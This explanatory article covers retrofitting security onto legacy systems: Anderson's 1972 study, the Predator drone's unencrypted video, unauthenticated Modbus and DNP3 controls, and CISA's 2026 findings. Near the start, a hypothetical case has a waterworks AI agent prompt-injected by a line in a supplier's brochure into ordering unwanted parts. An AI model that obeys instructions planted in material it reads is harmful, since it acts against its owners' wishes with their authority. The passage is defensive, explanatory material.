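# Retrofitting security onto AI systems in legacy infrastructure

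## What it means to retrofit security, and why AI agents raise the question

Retrofitting security means adding a protective measure to a system that people already use, such as a login on a machine that shipped without one, a cryptographic check on previously unprotected messages, or a rule that a person must approve actions that software used to take alone. Engineers mostly face this problem in legacy systems, meaning equipment or software still in service that its owner cannot reasonably protect against current threats as it stands. The Predator drone's unencrypted video link is a well-known military example. The installed base (all the units already in use) is usually a greater difficulty than inventing the measure, because any change must reach those units or remain compatible with them.

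AI agents have revived this old problem. An AI agent is software in which an AI model decides on actions and carries them out through tools, such as database queries, email accounts or machine controls. Plants, hospitals, offices and armed forces are now connecting agents to much older systems, while the methods for securing the agents themselves are still changing.

### Adding AI to an old system, and securing an AI already at work

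That last sentence describes two different jobs. One is to put an AI component into an old system. Organisations typically deploy AI within their existing IT infrastructure, according to *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, other US agencies and agencies of four allied countries. The old system stays as it is, and the AI has to work with its logins, message formats and timing. For example, a records system from the 1990s has accounts for clerks, so an agent added to it probably gets a clerk's account and all of a clerk's permissions.

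The other job is to add security to an AI component that is already running. By then, the agent and everything people have connected to it are part of the installed base.

Suppose a waterworks connects an agent to its maintenance records in January so that it can read fault reports and order spare parts. By June, forty suppliers are sending it documents, and the engineers learn about prompt injection, in which an AI model wrongly treats text placed in the material it reads as an instruction. A line in a supplier's brochure could lead the agent to order something nobody wanted. The engineers would like a person to approve each order, but the purchasing software has no step for that, and staff have come to rely on same-day delivery. The engineers now have to secure an agent that is already in use, and the maintenance records it depends on are still old and awkward to work with. Most agents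 in infrastructure will end up with both problems.

The NSA and its partners wrote that organisations will have to update their AI systems as researchers find new weaknesses. They said organisations should run a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security whenever a new version of a model replaces the old one. This takes more work than testing a small patch to ordinary software, because a new model may behave differently on tasks unrelated to the fix.

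Mistakes have physical effects when the old system is operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control processes such as pumps, turbines and substations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* defines OT as programmable devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. *Improvements Needed in Addressing Risks to Operational Technology* (2024), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a pipeline, where a sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, the controller sends commands to the valves, and an operator watches and can step in. Governments have since written guidance on AI in OT.

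### Anderson's warning of 1972

The best-known early statement that security is hard to add later comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, some with none, to share the same computers, and it engaged a panel of specialists to plan the research. In the panel's view, unless a system is designed to be secure from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

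The reasoning was technical. Designers of commercial computers had planned for accidents, such as a faulty program straying into another user's data. Nobody had planned for a user who meant to get in. To stop that user, Anderson argued, the machine needs a check on every reference that any program makes to data or to another program. The check must resist tampering, it must always run, and it must be small enough for people to test it completely. One Honeywell computer of the time confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check while the operating system did work on the user's behalf. That operating system ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine. An outer layer does not help much here, since the missing check belongs inside operations that the outer layer never sees. (An AI agent that reads a stranger's email while holding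 its owner's access rights is in a somewhat similar position: it acts on one party's words with another party's powers.)

Anderson also put prices on the alternatives. The figures are the panel's estimates, in 1972 dollars.

| State of the system | Cost to the owner, per system | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0 | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of the operating system rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
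| Redesigned and rewritten from scratch | $10 million | Attack blocked |

A real case supports the second row. After a test team broke into a large system, its user and its manufacturer made more than 250 changes to the operating system, which with testing took 10 to 15 person-years over six months. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort. This is only one case, and Anderson did not name the system. Still, the panel had estimated that an attacker would need up to three person-months to find a leftover flaw in a repaired system, so if anything it overestimated how much repairs help. The "Attack blocked" entry is more doubtful, because nobody had yet built the system in that row.

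Anderson wrote mainly about single machines. The argument gets stronger when many machines follow one design, because everything that engineers build to work with a flawed design shares the flaw. If a message format has no place for proof of origin, the devices that send messages in that format, the programs that store them and the instruments that test them all lack that proof too. Anderson came close to this point in a passage on networks, writing that computers accepted each other's messages on the questionable assumption that the other computer was secure, and that a malicious user who controlled one computer might compromise the whole network.

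The 1972 claim was narrower than the version people often repeat, which covers every kind of late protection. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, was concerned with malicious users who already had legitimate access and could write programs. The study described the remedies for outside threats, such as intercepted communications, as largely well understood, and it proposed new encryption equipment for terminals and lines. Anderson was also fairly hopeful about old machines on which users could only query a database, since a user who cannot program has few means of attack. He accepted that the Air Force could not replace its existing computers and their applications even if secure ones came on the market, so someone would have to examine repairs as a stopgap. The study therefore supports the rule that adding protection around a system, or restricting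 what its users can do, is much more promising than adding a missing control at its core.

### A sensor and a display

Trouble can spread from one device to the next. Suppose a water company owns a sensor that measures the level in a reservoir, and the town owns a display, from a different maker, that shows the level to an operator in its control room. Every few seconds the sensor sends a short message with a number in it, and the display shows any number that arrives in the right format. This ability of equipment and software from different makers or owners to work together is called interoperability. But the display would also show a number from a false message in the right format, and the operator might open a valve because of it.

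The town lacks authentication, a check that a message comes from its stated sender. The usual remedy is signing. The sensor attaches a cryptographic check value to each reading, and the display uses it to confirm who sent the reading and that nobody altered it on the way. Anyone can still read the number unless the town also uses encryption, which makes the content unreadable without the key. A town that worries about false levels but does not mind who knows the true one needs only signing.

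Suppose the water company goes first and installs new software that signs its readings. The old display may ignore the extra characters, leaving the operator no safer than before, or it may fail to recognise the longer message and show nothing. If the town goes first and sets a new display to reject unsigned readings, the screen stays blank because the old sensor cannot sign. Both devices must change before either owner can demand authentication from the other.

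The town could let the new display accept both signed and unsigned messages for a while. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), an Internet Architecture Board document, distinguishes this kind of coexistence from a "flag day", when everyone switches at once. A flag day becomes impractical when many parties have to take part. But as long as both methods work, an attacker can choose the weaker one and send a false unsigned reading to the control room's screen.

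Signing also creates work that continues after installation. Someone has to generate the keys, load them onto both devices, protect them, renew them and eventually destroy them. This work is called key management, and for a sensor at a remote reservoir, each key change may require a technician to visit the site.

If the sensor cannot run the new software, the water company can put a gateway in front of it, a device or program that adds protection without changing the old system. The gateway signs each reading on the sensor's behalf. The short cable between the two is unchanged, and Thaler warned that a translator in the middle of a path can weaken protection between the two ends and is an attractive target. By 1972, Air Force commands had tried something similar inside their computers, placing large software packages between applications and the operating system. Anderson found that these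 packages used a great deal of storage and running time and offered little protection against a hostile programmer.

Running time matters because every process has a latency budget, the longest delay it tolerates between a message or decision and its effect. A reservoir fills slowly, so its operator will not notice if a signature takes half a second to check. Equipment that must cut off a current almost immediately cannot wait that long. An agent adds more delay because its model needs time to produce each decision, and a human approval step can take minutes.

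The water company may also find that only the sensor's maker can alter its software, and that the maker wants to sell a new model instead. This is vendor lock-in, where a customer depends on one supplier because changing or repairing a product without it is too costly or impossible. Suppliers have some reason to maintain lock-in. The economists Farrell and Klemperer argued in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that incompatible products are often more profitable than compatible ones, especially for dominant firms with many existing customers, and that firms therefore probably choose incompatibility too often.

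### Why each owner waits

Even if the makers are willing, each owner has a reason to wait for the other to go first. Suppose new software costs the town $10,000, and ending false readings is worth $30,000 to it. The town gains $20,000 if the water company upgrades too, but loses $10,000 if it doesn't. Going first therefore makes sense only if the town thinks the chance that the water company will follow is greater than one in three.

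That is an easy bet with one sensor. But the display might have ten sensors, each with a different owner, and a single setting that accepts unsigned readings from either all of them or none. If the town is 90 per cent sure of each owner separately, the chance that all ten follow is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, which barely justifies the money. An eleventh sensor lowers the chance to 31 per cent, and it makes sense for the town to wait. Each owner can make the same calculation about the town and the other owners.

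Economists have modeled this kind of waiting. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) showed that an industry does not get stuck with an inferior standard if all firms have identical preferences and complete information, but it can get stuck when information is incomplete, as it is for the town. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) added the effect of equipment already in use. When a change has to be gradual, those who move early bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility, and the result can be what Farrell and Saloner called "excess inertia". A new standard can also be adopted so quickly that it strands the owners of old equipment. A display that suddenly rejected unsigned readings would do this to the owners of the last few old sensors.

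Thaler saw the same pattern in Internet protocols. Where a change pays off only after many others have made it, "the natural incentive is often to delay transitioning". Outsiders can change that incentive with a subsidy, free software or a legal deadline, such as the one that ended analogue television broadcasts in the United States in June 2009. They can also help competitors move together. Thaler credited the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, with much of the success of World IPv6 Launch, when competing companies turned on a newer version of the Internet's addressing system at the same time, so none had to go first.

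### What to ask of each case

Retrofits involve such different equipment that comparing them requires a few fixed questions. The first is what the designers left out and why. Anderson's explanation for commercial computers was that their makers thought a deliberate attack was unrealistic. Elsewhere, designers may have omitted a check because it took too long or because a partner's equipment could not handle it. The reason matters because a tight limit on latency usually still applies at the time of the repair, while a mistaken assumption may have been abandoned long before.

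It also matters who can change the system, whether the owner, the maker, or a standards body on which both depend. The Air Force owned its computers, but their manufacturers wrote and maintained the operating systems, and Anderson warned that the next update could bring a new security problem. He recommended the secured query systems only where the Air Force would need no further updates from the manufacturer. Going without updates is a drastic way to end dependence on a vendor, and it also gives up the vendor's repairs.

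The budget for a retrofit has to cover more than the purchase price. Thaler listed operating tools, staff training, billing and legal obligations among the expenses that planners forget. A retrofit can also interrupt operations. GAO reported that owners often have to take OT components offline to install a security patch, so patches may come late in sectors such as energy, where equipment must stay available. Many older devices cannot authenticate commands or run modern encryption, so owners have to replace them to fix the problem fully.

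The headline figure for a retrofit can overstate how far the change got. A maker may have published a fix that few owners installed, or owners may have installed it and left it switched off. In the control room with ten sensors, replacing nine makes the project 90 per cent complete by any ordinary count, but the display must still accept unsigned readings from the tenth. Because the display has only one setting, it then accepts unsigned readings from anyone.

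## The unencrypted video link of the Predator drone

The US Defense Department first bought the Predator drone in 1994 as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. It sent live video to its crew and later to soldiers on the ground. For more than a decade, much of that video was unencrypted, so outsiders could watch it. The military knew of the weakness in the 1990s. In 2009 it planned to encrypt the whole fleet by 2014, and by October 2012 it had encrypted 30 to 50 per cent of it.

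### Why the designers left encryption out

In early 1993 President Clinton complained that neither the armed forces nor the intelligence agencies could find the Serb artillery shelling Sarajevo. That July John Deutch, an undersecretary of defense, set requirements for a new drone. According to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), it had to fly 500 miles from its launch point, stay over a target for at least 24 hours and carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors. Deutch wanted it urgently, and by March 1996 the Army was flying Predators over Bosnia.

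Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist outside the Predator programme, suggested in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) that a device that could encrypt fast enough for video, still uncommon in 1995, might have made the aircraft much heavier and more expensive. Current and former officials gave the Wall Street Journal similar explanations, in a passage quoted in *17th December 2009* (Willison, 2009). They said a fix would have caused delays and raised the price, and some officials feared that it would slow the sharing of urgent data with allies and within the US military.

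Widely used encryption systems also did not fit the Predator easily because its manufacturer, General Atomics, used proprietary technology for some of the drone's communications, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*.

The designers left out encryption because of a physical limit on weight and because they saw little reason to worry about eavesdroppers. As Bellovin recalled, the Soviet Union had gone, and the remaining enemies seemed to be poor countries and insurgents who could not intercept American signals. The assumption about the enemy failed first. People in Bosnia said that live American military video was easier to pick up than the Disney Channel, according to *UAV video remains free to download*, a 2012 news article.

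Air Force officers discussed the weakness openly. In an October 1999 presentation, Major Jeffrey Stephenson noted that the Predator was "designed to operate with unencrypted data links", according to CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking*. He added that the coming high-altitude drones would be capable of encryption. The Air Force had hoped that one of these, Darkstar, would replace the Predator, but the Pentagon cancelled Darkstar that year. The hope of a replacement may have made it easier to leave the Predator's links unencrypted, since an owner has little reason to repair a machine it expects to scrap soon.

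### Thousands of receivers

Around 2002 the Air Force began giving ground troops ROVER, a terminal that showed them a drone's video directly. Its developers worked fast because lives depended on it. Existing military radios could not handle encrypted video from drones, so the developers received the unencrypted feed on separate equipment and passed it on to the radio network, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2010). ROVER was a very successful addition to a system already in use, but each new terminal that relied on unencrypted video would also have to be changed before the video could be encrypted.

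The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on Addressing Challenges for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010) states that by September 2010 the armed forces had 4,928 ROVERs and more than 1,750 of the Army's equivalent, with another 2,865 terminals on contract. In December 2009 a defence official told reporters that the upgrade had to reach at least 600 drones and thousands of ground stations, according to CBS News' *Insurgents Intercepted Drone Spy Videos*. That is roughly eleven terminals in use for every drone, although some drones never sent video to most of them.

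### The warnings and the laptops

Members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the unencrypted video in 2004 and 2005. They worried mainly that Russia or China might intercept the video, alter it and feed the false version to American commanders, according to *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009), which summarised a Wall Street Journal interview with two officers. Officials assumed that insurgents could not exploit the flaw, and senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concerns.

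Signing the video, even without encrypting it, would have let receivers detect a doctored picture. Receivers check a public-key signature with a key that is not secret, so the military could have given that key to any ally. The receivers would still have needed new software, but the tampering that the officers feared was in one respect easier to deal with than what happened later.

There was already some evidence that people outside the great powers could get the video. According to CBS News, a 2005 report for the director of the CIA concluded that a young relative of Saddam Hussein with a master's degree in computer science had probably downloaded unencrypted drone video before the 2003 invasion.

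American forces then found drone footage on a captured Shiite militant's laptop in Iraq. CBS News, following the Wall Street Journal, dated this find to December 2008 and finds on other laptops to July 2009, but De Luce dated the first evidence to July 2009. The earlier date is more likely, because the Journal's account covers both finds and De Luce could have left out the first. An unnamed source told the Journal that the July search turned up "days and days and hours and hours of proof".

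The Wall Street Journal published the story on 17 December 2009. Its opening, reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2009), reported that militants had captured the video with $26 commercial software and that officials had no evidence of militants taking control of a drone. *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) reports that a defence official told reporters the same day that the issue was old and the military had taken care of it. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had begun to address it only that year.

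### Why the controls had protection and the picture did not

The militants could watch the video but could not steer the drone, because the military had encrypted the control link from the start. In his December 2009 essay *Intercepting Predator Video*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that the control link mattered more and was also easier to protect, since the pilots sat at desks on American bases, where managing encryption keys is fairly simple. The video was harder to protect because it had to reach people of several nationalities and security clearances, on many kinds of terminal, in places that kept changing.

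Encrypting the data was, in Schneier's view, the easiest part of the job, and key management was the hard part. Under the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA), which supplies the military's encryption, the equipment also becomes classified and each user needs a clearance. (Plants that add keys and certificates to their control equipment have a related problem, but the equipment mostly stays where it is.)

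Suppose an American patrol and an allied unit move into the next valley, and a different drone arrives overhead. Both units need that drone's key to watch its video. The patrol's screen stays blank until the key arrives, and the rules may forbid giving the allied unit a key.

A single shared key would avoid some of this trouble, but Bellovin warned that simple schemes fail once an enemy compromises one ground station. The military would then have to change the key on every other terminal. In a comment under Schneier's essay, Nicholas Weaver argued that satellite television had already solved the problem. Each receiver has its own permanent key. The broadcaster encrypts the programme with a temporary key and sends out a copy of that key for each receiver, encrypted with the receiver's permanent key. When a receiver goes missing, the broadcaster stops sending its copy.

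If each copy takes 40 bytes, a full set for 6,678 terminals comes to about 270 kilobytes, which is very little compared with live video. Another commenter, writing as Cerebus, objected that a drone's operators do not always know who is receiving, and that some ground stations may not transmit and so cannot announce themselves. Registering every American terminal in advance would largely solve this, because the drone could send a copy for each one whether or not it was nearby. It would not help an ally who had just joined the operation with unregistered equipment.

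How well key management explains the lack of encryption also depends on which link the militants were watching, and the sources disagree about that. CBS News described interception of the satellite link that a Predator uses when terrain blocks direct contact with its operator. Wired's Danger Room blog, as Bellovin noted, described direct transmission from the aircraft. If the satellite link ran only between the aircraft and its base, its keys would have been nearly as easy to manage as those for the controls, and Schneier's explanation would be much weaker. But the military also used commercial satellites to distribute Predator video widely, so even the satellite signal may have had many legitimate viewers.

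### Was it right to leave the video open?

Schneier thought that leaving the video unencrypted was "almost certainly the right decision". He thought an eavesdropper would gain little, since scraps of video without context are rarely useful. Encryption could leave soldiers without video when a key failed, delay a drone's move to a new area and prevent allies from watching. Replying to readers, however, he called his verdict a guess and said he lacked the information for a full analysis.

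Bellovin compared the same two dangers, deaths from key management failures and deaths from interception, but stressed that the balance between them changes over time. When the designers chose unencrypted video, most opponents may have been unable to intercept it. The military then built many ground stations to that design. By the time advanced electronics had become common, Bellovin wrote, "the ability to upgrade quickly is gone".

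Whether to encrypt the video depends partly on how often enemies would intercept it. Suppose that losing the picture does a patrol ten times as much harm as having an enemy watch it. Open video is then the better choice as long as there are fewer than ten interceptions for every key failure that encryption would cause. That condition is easy to meet if only a foreign intelligence service can intercept the signal. If militants can do it every day with $26 software, a commander should probably encrypt.

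The evidence of actual harm is mixed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said there were no reports of operational damage. Security Magazine's *Predator Video Intercepts "No Big Deal"* (2010) reported that the head of Air Force intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance made Schneier's argument, asking what an enemy could gain without knowing the context. But harm could have gone unnoticed, because American forces would not usually learn why a militia had left a house before a raid. *Drones*, a blog post by wjw (2009), quotes an officer who told the Army Times that an Iranian-backed militia sometimes seemed to have "better early warning" of American actions. That was the officer's impression, and nobody has shown that drone video supplied the warning.

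An Israeli case is harder to dismiss. In September 1997, commandos landed in Lebanon and walked into an ambush by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Thirteen years later, *Hezbollah Claims it Hacked Israeli Drone Video Feeds (Updated)* (2010) reported a statement by the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, that Hezbollah had analysed intercepted drone video and worked out where the Israelis were planning to operate. Nasrallah had reason to boast, but military sources told The Jerusalem Post that an Israeli panel of experts, which had not yet finished its work, was close to agreeing with him. The 2010 article put the dead at twelve and the Post at eleven.

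If the panel was right, the case weakens both arguments. Schneier had doubted that militants would spot troops on video and attack them, but Hezbollah seems to have done something close to that by studying video of an area the Israelis planned to raid. Bellovin had accepted that insurgents might have been unable to intercept such video in the mid-1990s, but Hezbollah apparently did so within two years of the Predator's first flights over Bosnia.

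Schneier's argument is most convincing for the first Predators, which the military needed in Bosnia immediately. It is much weaker for the years around 2000, which were probably the cheapest time to add encryption. The Air Force already knew about the weakness and had lost its planned replacement for the Predator, and troops did not yet have thousands of ROVERs.

As a middle course, Schneier wanted the NSA to develop light, commercial-grade encryption for such cases, with keys that people without clearances could hold, even if they sometimes read the keys out over insecure telephone lines. This would have stopped people who depended on $26 software, though it might not have stopped Russia or China.

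### The repair

The 2014 target came from the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), dated 18 May, seven months before the Journal's story. Defense One's *Encryption of Predator video feeds will take time* (2009) reported that the Air Force had already begun encrypting its drones but did not expect to finish before 2014. Officials said systems in the most threatened areas came first.

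Partial progress was worth more here than in the control room with ten sensors, because an encrypted drone protects its own video even if the next drone has no encryption. The difficulty is that every unit that depends on a drone's video must have a compatible terminal and key before the crew can turn encryption on.

The services had trouble sharing video even without encryption. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) described two Army drones, the Shadow and the Hunter, that could each send information to their own ground stations but not to each other's. The Pentagon required interoperability in general terms but had not written detailed standards, so each service used its own. Forces in the field linked the systems with technical patches, which slowed the data and could let a moving target escape. GAO had found two years earlier that passing information to several services took hours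 or days in some cases.

Encryption makes it harder to keep using a translating device between a drone and a foreign ground station. The device must decrypt the video, convert it and encrypt it again, which takes time and puts a set of keys in one more place. A shared standard would make the device unnecessary, but someone has to impose that standard. GAO counted at least five organisations that the Pentagon had set up to promote interoperability and deal with other drone problems, and concluded that none had, or had used, enough authority to enforce it.

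Progress on a common standard was slow. In September 2010, nine months after the disclosure, the Department of Defense was still planning to develop an interoperability profile for encrypting the direct link from drones. Meanwhile, a working group was looking for ways to protect the exposed signals of all reconnaissance aircraft, crewed and uncrewed. In the longer term, the department wanted to replace analogue signals with digital ones that used Type 1 encryption, the NSA's category for protecting classified information. This was much closer to the heavy system Schneier had expected the military to choose than to the light one he recommended.

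Communications capacity was another limit. Encrypted video could need up to twice the bandwidth and processing time of ordinary video, according to Defense One's *Encryption* (2010), and some commanders had to choose between unencrypted video and none. A commander in that position would have found it hard to give up the video. The doubling seems high for encryption alone, since modern ciphers add little to message size, and it may reflect the older equipment involved.

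Weight remained the main obstacle on the aircraft. *UAV video remains free to download* explained that installing an encryption box often meant removing other equipment. In October 2012 Danger Room reported that the military was 30 to 50 per cent done encrypting the feeds. Based on that report, *Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video* stated that more than half of the Predators and Reapers (the Predator's larger successor) were still broadcasting without encryption. Much of the fleet was thus still open three years after the disclosure, which fits Bellovin's point about slow upgrades.

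Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's combat aircraft, said it needed encryption that was small and light and used very little power, so that existing drones could carry it. In April 2013 the Air Force requested $2 million to start developing a smaller encryption device for the Common Data Link, the Pentagon's standard for sending reconnaissance data between aircraft and the ground. This was about 5 per cent of the link's $40.5 million budget for fiscal year 2014. The schedule in the U.S. Air Force's *Common Data Link (CDL)* (2013) ran to the end of fiscal year 2018.

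The new device would still have had to be fitted to existing systems. By the Air Force's count, changes to the Common Data Link affected more than 10,000 aircraft and ground systems. The central programme would pay to develop the device, but each programme that used the link would have to pay for its own units and their installation. A programme with a tight budget therefore had a reason to wait, even after the engineers had solved the weight problem.

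It is unclear whether the Air Force met its 2014 target. A development project continued until 2018, but that does not prove a delay, because drones could have used older and heavier encryption in the meantime. Still, Schneier predicted in 2009 that encrypted video by 2014 was not "even remotely possible" unless the NSA relaxed its rules, and the 2012 figures made the target look difficult.

### Optional signing on small drones

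Many small drones use MAVLink, a protocol for exchanging commands and status messages with a ground station. Its second version lets the drone and the station sign their messages, so a drone that checks signatures can reject a stranger's command. The owner has to put the same secret key on both, and replace it on both if either one is stolen.

Signing is optional in MAVLink, so people with older equipment can keep flying. The number of drones running version 2 is therefore a poor guide to how many are protected, since a drone may support signing but still obey unsigned commands because its owner never turned the check on.

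## Industrial control messages without authentication

Many pumps, valves and circuit breakers obey messages that carry no proof of who sent them. Two of the most common formats for these messages are Modbus, which Modicon introduced for factory controllers in 1979, and DNP3, which electricity and water companies have used since the 1990s to communicate with remote sites. Neither originally had authentication. Standards bodies have since published secure versions of both, but few plants have adopted them.

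### Why a controller accepts any sender

A Modbus command contains the number of the receiving device, a code for the action, some data and a checksum. The controller recalculates the checksum and discards the message if electrical noise has changed it on the way. This does not stop forged commands, because the formula is public and uses no secret key, so an attacker can calculate a valid checksum. DNP3 messages also give the sender's address, but the sender fills that in and the receiver cannot check it.

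Omitting authentication was reasonable when messages travelled over a cable between two cabinets and anyone who wanted to send a command had to be in the building. Wagner, Heye and colleagues (2024), in *MADTLS*, attribute the lack of security in industrial networks mainly to this physical separation from attackers, which seemed sufficient at the time. The simplicity of Modbus also helped it spread by making it easy for devices to work together. Owners later connected their plants to office networks and the Internet, so many more people could now send the same messages.

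With DNP3 Secure Authentication, a device that receives an important command responds with a challenge. The control centre must then return a check value that it can calculate only with a secret key the two share. Modbus Security sends ordinary Modbus messages through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. OPC UA, a newer standard for exchanging data between machines from different manufacturers, has included signing and encryption from the start.

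Modbus has had a secure version only since 2018, according to *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026). That is later than the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) suggested in February 2026, when it said that secure versions of industrial control protocols had existed for over two decades, according to MeriTalk. The paper also notes that production machines commonly stay in use for 10 to 15 years or longer, so a factory that bought a machine in 2017 may run it without the secure version of Modbus until 2032.

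### The heating outage in Lviv

In January 2024 a cyberattack on a municipal heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings for almost two days in freezing weather. In an analysis published that July, the security company Dragos found that the attackers had sent Modbus commands to the heating company's controllers, which then gave false measurements and malfunctioned.

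Authentication would have made this attack harder, because a controller that checked signatures would have rejected commands from any computer without a key. But an intruder who takes over a computer that has one can send properly signed commands, so the company would still have had to protect its control room.

Many attacks on plants also succeed because of simpler mistakes. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. An industry coalition said many of the affected devices should never have been on the Internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with ordinary office equipment. The owners of those devices should take them off the Internet and set passwords before spending anything on signing. Message authentication mainly helps against intruders who have got past such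 basic defences, as the attackers in Lviv had.

### What owners told CISA

CISA published the study *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate* on 10 February 2026. The title recalls "Why Johnny Can't Encrypt", a 1999 experiment in which most participants failed to use an email encryption program correctly. CISA likewise suspected that the technology existed but people could not use it. CISA worked with equipment makers and standards organisations, and interviewed owners and operators about what motivated them to secure their messages and what stopped them, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases "Barriers to Secure OT Communication" Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). The interviewees came from water and wastewater, transportation, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture.

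Cost was a primary barrier. Upgrading a component for secure communication could cost as much as the original component, and some makers charged a licence fee on top, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Owners also had to pay for training, certificate management systems and proof that they complied with regulations. They often preferred to spend the money on monitoring or segmentation (dividing a network into zones with controlled crossings between them), whose costs were easier to predict. A single firewall can also shield a hundred old controllers, whereas owners have to add message signing to each one.

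CISA doubts that segmentation alone is enough. GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA's OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that attackers, including some working for the Chinese state, have repeatedly reached American field networks that their owners believed were separate. CISA also learned of an owner who had to remove an entire system after the vendor of its proprietary technology went out of business.

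Most of CISA's interviewees found certificates difficult and needed outside contractors to manage them. A certificate is a digital document in which an authority confirms that a key belongs to a particular device, and it usually has an expiry date. If a pressure sensor's certificate expires, the sensor still works, but the controller that should shut down the boiler may discard the sensor's warning. Owners told CISA that they feared losing safety messages this way, and some considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them once they trusted the system.

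In many companies, operators look after the sensor and a security team looks after the certificates, but neither is fully responsible for renewals, so it is often unclear who should have renewed that certificate. The security team may not know that the boiler depends on the sensor, and the operators may not know that the sensor has a certificate. Carlson, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *Do IT Cryptographic Security Controls Work for Energy Systems?*, found that changing keys is so awkward that energy equipment typically keeps the same keys for the life of the device. That avoids the expiry problem, but a stolen key may work for decades.

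Owners also worried that encryption would hide the contents of messages from their own monitoring equipment as well as from intruders. Many of them watch their networks for unusual messages. Carlson and colleagues gave the example of an intruder using DNP3's file transfer function to copy files between machines. A monitor could detect the transfer in readable traffic, but if the traffic were encrypted, it could detect only that two devices were in contact.

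An interview study like this one is good evidence of owners' reasons but weaker evidence of how often each reason is decisive.

### Signing broadly and encrypting selectively

CISA advised owners to sign OT messages broadly and encrypt only those with sensitive contents, such as passwords and key exchanges, although many interviewees assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything. Monitoring equipment can still read a command that is signed but not encrypted. For most plants, as for the town with the reservoir display, signing matters more than encryption.

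CISA suggested starting with remote access and firmware uploads (firmware is the software built into a device). It also suggested that owners sign and check messages for a while without discarding those that fail. False commands still get through meanwhile, but the owner finds out which devices have the wrong key or a slow clock before these faults can stop production. If the owner never starts discarding messages that fail, the plant remains as easy to command as before, although the owner may notice an attack sooner.

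The available technology does not always fit this advice. Carlson and colleagues pointed out that standard TLS 1.3, the current version, does not allow signing without encryption. OPC UA and older versions of TLS allow it.

Wagner and colleagues proposed a more exact solution, a protocol that lets a plant decide which parts of a message each monitoring device may read or change, down to single bits. They noted that most rules in a popular intrusion detector use nothing in a Modbus message past the code for the action, so a monitor could do much of its work with very limited access. But the devices at both ends must support the protocol, so it is more useful for new plants than for old ones.

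Carlson and colleagues were more sceptical than CISA about cryptography inside a substation. They worked for Dragos, Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories and the utility Duke Energy. Schweitzer makes protective relays, which detect electrical faults and signal circuit breakers to cut the current. For relays and similar equipment, they recommended either no cryptography or, where the threat justified it, a very simple kind that could run for 10 to 15 years without an upgrade.

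They argued that security software can make a relay less reliable. A modern relay contains over 600,000 lines of code, of which only 7 per cent directly protect the grid. OpenSSL, a common package for TLS, has over 500,000 lines. According to figures they took from earlier work at Schweitzer, growth from 500,000 to a million lines raises the share of time that software faults disable the relay from 223 to 316 millionths, or from about 117 to 166 minutes a year.

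The comparison probably overstates the time that signing adds, because the figures depend only on the number of lines of code, and a device that only signs messages does not need all of OpenSSL. Still, an owner should weigh the extra 49 minutes or so against the chance of a false command, which may be very small for a relay in a locked building with no outside connection.

### A three-millisecond limit in substations

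Some messages must arrive so quickly that signing them is difficult even on a fast network. IEC 61850, a family of standards for communication in electrical substations, sets a maximum end-to-end delay of 3 milliseconds for certain protection messages. When a relay detects a short circuit, for example, its message has to reach the breaker well within one cycle of the alternating current, which lasts 20 milliseconds in Europe. Owners told CISA that signing might take too long on devices with weak processors.

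Tanveer, Sinha and Kuo (2021), in *Secure Links*, measured the delay in secured exchanges between two industrial controllers that had to coordinate their valves while running a program for mixing and heating a fluid in two tanks. Averaged over a hundred exchanges, authentication and integrity checks without encryption took 1.87 ms with a lightweight cryptographic library and 3.03 ms with TLS. Adding encryption raised the delay to 3.34 ms with the library and 4.8 to 4.9 ms with TLS.

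At face value, the lightweight method takes 62 per cent of the 3 ms limit and TLS slightly exceeds it. The comparison is only illustrative. The messages went between mixer controllers and did not follow IEC 61850, and a relay with a faster processor would do better. The standard sets a maximum, while Tanveer and colleagues reported averages, so some exchanges using the lightweight method may have taken much longer than its 1.87 ms average. They also described the figures both as latency and as overhead, so it is unclear whether they include the time an unprotected message needs. The two controllers' clocks were synchronised over the network by a method that can be off by a good part of a millisecond, and the two results differ by only 1.16 ms.

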